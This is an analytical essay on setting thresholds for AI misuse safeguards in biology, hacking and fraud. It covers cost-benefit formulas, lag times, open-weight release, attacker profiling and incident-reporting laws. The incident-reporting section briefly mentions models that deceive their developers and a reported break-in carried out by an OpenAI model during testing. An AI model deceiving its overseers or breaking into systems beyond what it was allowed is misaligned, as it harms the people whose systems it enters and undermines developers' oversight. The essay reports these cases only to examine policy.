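Here *p* is the chance of misuse over some period, *L* is the loss if it happens, *s* is the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and *C* is their cost over the same period. In a hypothetical example, misuse has a 2% chance of happening this year and would cost $10 billion, and safeguards would prevent half the loss. The safeguards are then worth up to 0.02 × $10 billion × 0.5 = $100 million. If they cost $20 million, they are worth buying whenever the chance of misuse is above 0.4%, so a forecast of 2% could be four times the true chance without changing the decision.

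Filters take engineering work, and they also block some legitimate requests from biologists and security testers. The share of misuse they prevent is usually smaller than the share of harmful requests the model refuses, because some of the attackers it turns away will succeed with another model.

When forecasters disagree widely, the rule's result depends more on whose estimate is used. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates for a catastrophic outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. Suppose the outbreak would cost $1 trillion and one company's safeguards would prevent 5% of the expected loss, which is probably an overestimate. The safeguards are worth $2.5 million at the low estimate and $500 million at the high one. Someone who finds both estimates equally plausible should use their average, which makes the safeguards worth about $250 million.

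High estimates therefore count for much more than low ones. This is appropriate if the high estimates might be correct, but it also lets a few alarmists dominate the result, as happened with the means in Lugar's survey. Forecasters with good track records should get more weight.

### Why the shortest lag matters more than the median

Suppose safeguards take three months to build and a company starts only when somebody demonstrates the threat. The median lag from demonstration to use is two years, but for one threat in ten the lag is a month or less. The safeguards will be late for every threat with a lag under three months, which is at least one in ten, even though the median lag would leave 21 months to spare.

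In the earlier example, if safeguards are late for a tenth of the threats, a tenth of the $100 million benefit is lost, so starting before the demonstration is worth up to $10 million extra. Starting early would be worth $1 billion if the possible loss were $1 trillion, but only $10,000 if it were $10 million, and waiting would then be sensible. This assumes that late safeguards prevent nothing, which is roughly true of a single catastrophic attack but not of fraud, because late safeguards can still stop later cases of fraud.

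A company can also shorten the three months by building safeguards early and switching them on later, since most of the burden on users starts only when they are on. The threshold rules in company frameworks, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", could have two triggers, a low one for building the safeguards and a higher one for using them. If switching them on takes a week, only threats with a lag of under a week will arrive before the safeguards are on. This still fails when attackers move first, as they often do with new software flaws.

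### Biology, hacking and fraud

| Threat | Possible loss | Lag from demonstration to use | False alarms | Where the threshold should sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100,000 deaths or more in one attack | Unknown | Nearly all warnings of mass-casualty attacks so far | At early signs of capability |
| Hacking | From almost nothing to billions of dollars | From negative to many years | Common for single flaws, rarer for broad methods | At capability, with safeguards already built |
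| Fraud | About $40,000 per AI-linked complaint | Over two years for cloned voices, about six for fake video | Few, though several forecasts came true late | At the first cases of misuse |

Delaying a safeguard against fraud is affordable. If a safeguard would have prevented 5% of the AI-linked losses that the FBI recorded in 2025, each month of delay would have cost about $3.7 million. Spending six months learning how the scams work would have cost about $22 million and might have made the safeguard work better. A fraud threshold is still possible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from Meta's 2025 framework that covers automated scams causing widespread economic damage.

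In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify a similar rule for hacking. For each kind of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They adjust the total for how freely people can use the model. Their central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access.

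These figures rest largely on the researchers' assumptions and leave out any benefit to defenders. They would also be hard to check. Existing cybercrime is estimated to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, a range so wide that an extra $68 billion could go undetected.

Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. This trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, while the earlier models they list never did. The lower confidence limit on the success rate must be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from setting off the trigger, but with their statistical method a single success is enough. Ten attempts are also likely to miss a model that succeeds 5% of the time,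 since it would fail all ten about 60% of the time. Sixty attempts would reduce that chance to about 5%.

For biology, they found no defensible number because there are almost no attacks from which to estimate any part of the formula. They describe a possible future trigger that would require AI to at least double the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, by helping with the hardest practical stages.

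A trigger like this is stricter when evidence is scarce. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that AI multiplied success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a 90th percentile of roughly 2.1. The trial didn't test the stages that matter most, but its results would have set off a trigger of this kind applied to its tasks, mainly because the trial was small. A larger trial with the same central estimate might not have set it off. This strictness is reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, and it gives companies a reason to pay for better trials.

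The same rule can therefore serve all three threats, though the trigger has to vary. Acting whenever testers cannot rule out a capability suits biology but would be useless for fraud, because nearly every good text generator can help a scammer.

### Capability, uplift or observed misuse?

The disagreement over when to act is partly about whether it is worse to act too early or too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a description of the "evidence dilemma," in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

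The best argument for acting on capability is that acting late can do far more damage than acting early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that when a harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of early action often grows only linearly. If a harm doubles every month, waiting three months makes it eight times as large, whereas three months of extra filtering is three times the burden of one month. Early warnings can also produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes an account of early research on the ozone layer and global warming, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, which prompted people to look for it.

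Many harms don't grow exponentially, though, and early measures can be poorly targeted. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms but accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire. As a compromise, it proposes working on some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities.

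People who would wait for measured uplift can point to trials that found little. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a RAND experiment in which 45 people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. On this view, a company that acts on test scores alone may restrict useful research to prevent a danger that doesn't exist.

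But small trials like Active Site's can miss a real effect, and waiting for their results delays safeguards. If a trial takes a year and safeguards take three months to build, a company that starts the trial when it releases a model, and waits for the result before building safeguards, has no protection against misuse for the first 15 months. Uplift trials are therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep a precaution than whether to start one.

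Responding to observed misuse has the advantage that real attacks show what needs fixing. Attackers have often used simpler methods than the ones experts feared, and Jackson and colleagues warn that company thresholds focus too much on novel threats and too little on common ones. But misuse may begin long before anyone detects it, and in biology the first known case could be the catastrophe that the threshold was meant to prevent.

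False alarms are the main drawback of acting early, and a rule for setting thresholds can account for them. Suppose each alarm leads a company to spend $20 million, and one alarm in fifty is right. Fifty alarms cost $1 billion, and the correct one saves $5 billion if safeguards prevent half of a $10 billion loss. Acting on every alarm is then well worth it, even though 98% are false. But if the false alarms lead staff to neglect the safeguards until they prevent only a tenth of the loss, the saving falls to $1 billion, which only covers the spending. Companies can limit this damage by stating in advance what evidence would let them lift a precaution.

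### When nobody can recall the model

Responding to misuse works only if the developer still controls the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains why responding fails for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, repair their safeguards or see how people use them, and users can retrain them to remove their safety behaviour.

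The decision to release therefore has to account for misuse in all later years. A $10 billion loss with a 2% chance of happening each year has about an 18% chance of happening within ten years. If withholding the model would prevent half of that loss, withholding it would be worth about $900 million over the ten years, compared with $100 million over one year.

That figure assumes nobody else releases a similar model. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If another developer publishes an equally capable model a year later, holding back avoids only one year's risk, and the value of doing so returns to about $100 million. The case for caution is therefore strongest for the first open model with a dangerous ability and much weaker once many others have it. The developer also has to weigh the benefits it would withhold, such as easier access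 for researchers and less concentration of power.

### Splitting a threshold into parts

Jackson and colleagues object to thresholds that sort models into safe and dangerous with a single yes or no. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which a change to one probability changes the others. Building and using one involves six steps:

1. Break the threshold into variables, such as how convincing AI-written messages are and how well email filters work.
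2. Give each variable a few possible states.
3. Link the variables that affect one another.
4. Estimate the probabilities from tests, incident data and expert judgement.
5. Update them when new evidence arrives.
6. Decide which final probabilities require action, such as closer monitoring or a restricted release.

They use phishing as their example but sketch the network without filling in its numbers. A simple version could start from an experiment they cite, in which 54% of people clicked on personalised AI-written emails and 12% on ordinary phishing. Suppose filters let through 10% of each kind, and 20% of phishing emails are the AI-written kind. About 2% of all emails sent then lead to a click. If the AI-written share grows to 80%, the rate rises to 4.6%. If filters then improve to let through only 5%, it falls to 2.3%. A company that tracked only the model's writing ability would miss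 the effect of the filters.

The network can also work backwards. With the original numbers, a click raises the chance that the email was of the better kind from 20% to 53%.

The method needs good data and constant upkeep. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products, and that no dataset exists for checking when a risk becomes intolerable. Even phishing data are hard to interpret. Recorded attacks quadrupled between spring 2020 and spring 2025, but ChatGPT came out more than two years into that period. In biology, most of the probabilities would be expert guesses. A network would usefully show where experts disagree, but it would not make their guesses more accurate.

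### Stating the assumptions behind a test

A model's failure on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if several assumptions hold. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three for existing models: testers have thought of every important threat, a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task, and testers have brought out the model's full ability. It lists seven more for predicting what future models will do.

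Under their proposal, a developer would publish its assumptions and its reasons for believing them, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. Outside experts would then review the reasons. If the experts found the reasons inadequate, or if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, regulators could require development to stop.

Early warning depends most on the assumption that a milder ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for developers to run a test and respond. Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet predict the size of this gap, or even be sure that it exists. They also point out that evaluators have no track record of forecasting new abilities and may have few generations of models in which to build one.

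Read strictly, the proposal is close to a moratorium, because by its own account many of the assumptions can't currently be justified. A milder version would require publication and review without an automatic stop. That would still be useful, because a reader could see, for example, that a company was assuming six months between models when its last two had come three months apart.

### Describing the attacker first

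Zhang proposes that, before testing a model, developers profile the attackers they are worried about. Each profile rates an attacker on six attributes, each with four or five levels: skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time.

One sample profile is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has access to a university laboratory, can spend less than $1,000 and has several months. This person already knows the biology, so the test should use trained biologists and measure how much the model helps with planning. Another is a group of five criminals with more money and AI skill, but only about a week to act and little knowledge of the target, so the test should measure how much the model speeds up their research. A trial with undergraduates, like Active Site's, would be of little use for assessing either profile.

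The developer would publish its attacker profiles in its safety framework and explain in each model's release documents how the tests matched them. An independent body would check both and enter the profiles and results in a public register. Ideally it would register the profiles before the results were known, so that the developer could not choose an attacker to suit its findings.

The levels are hard to apply consistently. Zhang says the researcher has little experience with AI beyond basic consumer products, but rates the same person at a level meant for people who run their own models. A larger problem is that the profiles describe what attackers could do, but not how many people have those abilities or want to use them. The history of bioterrorism suggests that lack of motive rules out more people than lack of skill. The profiles can therefore improve estimates of whether an attack would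 succeed, but not of how often people will attempt one.

### What would incident reports add?

Better records of real misuse would improve every estimate in the rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on incident reporting and safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

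These reports should make the record less dependent on what companies choose to publish. They could reveal incidents that would otherwise stay secret and give more accurate dates for them. Anterola and colleagues think such reports could become an "invaluable resource" for estimating risk.

But the laws focus on catastrophes, which both states define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. As passed in 2025, SB 53 requires developers to report catastrophic harm, as well as deaths or injuries caused by tampering with a model, stealing it or losing control of it. They must also report a model that deceives them in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, unless this happens during a test. Most known AI misuse, including the $25 million Arup fraud and probably the 2025 espionage campaign, would fall outside these categories.

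One serious case has already fallen outside a safety law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in by OpenAI's model, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake. The law probably did not apply because nobody was hurt and the model was being tested.

A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence of safety, especially since developers can't report what people do with open models on their own computers. The public will also see only part of what developers report, because SB 53 provides for anonymised yearly summaries.

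California may widen its AI safety rules. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports that OpenAI wants the law amended "to expand safeguards", and in November the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For forecasting, the most valuable addition would be reports of failed and minor attempts, including when each attempt occurred, when it was discovered and what kind of model access it involved. A few years of these reports could show whether attackers were getting closer to success.
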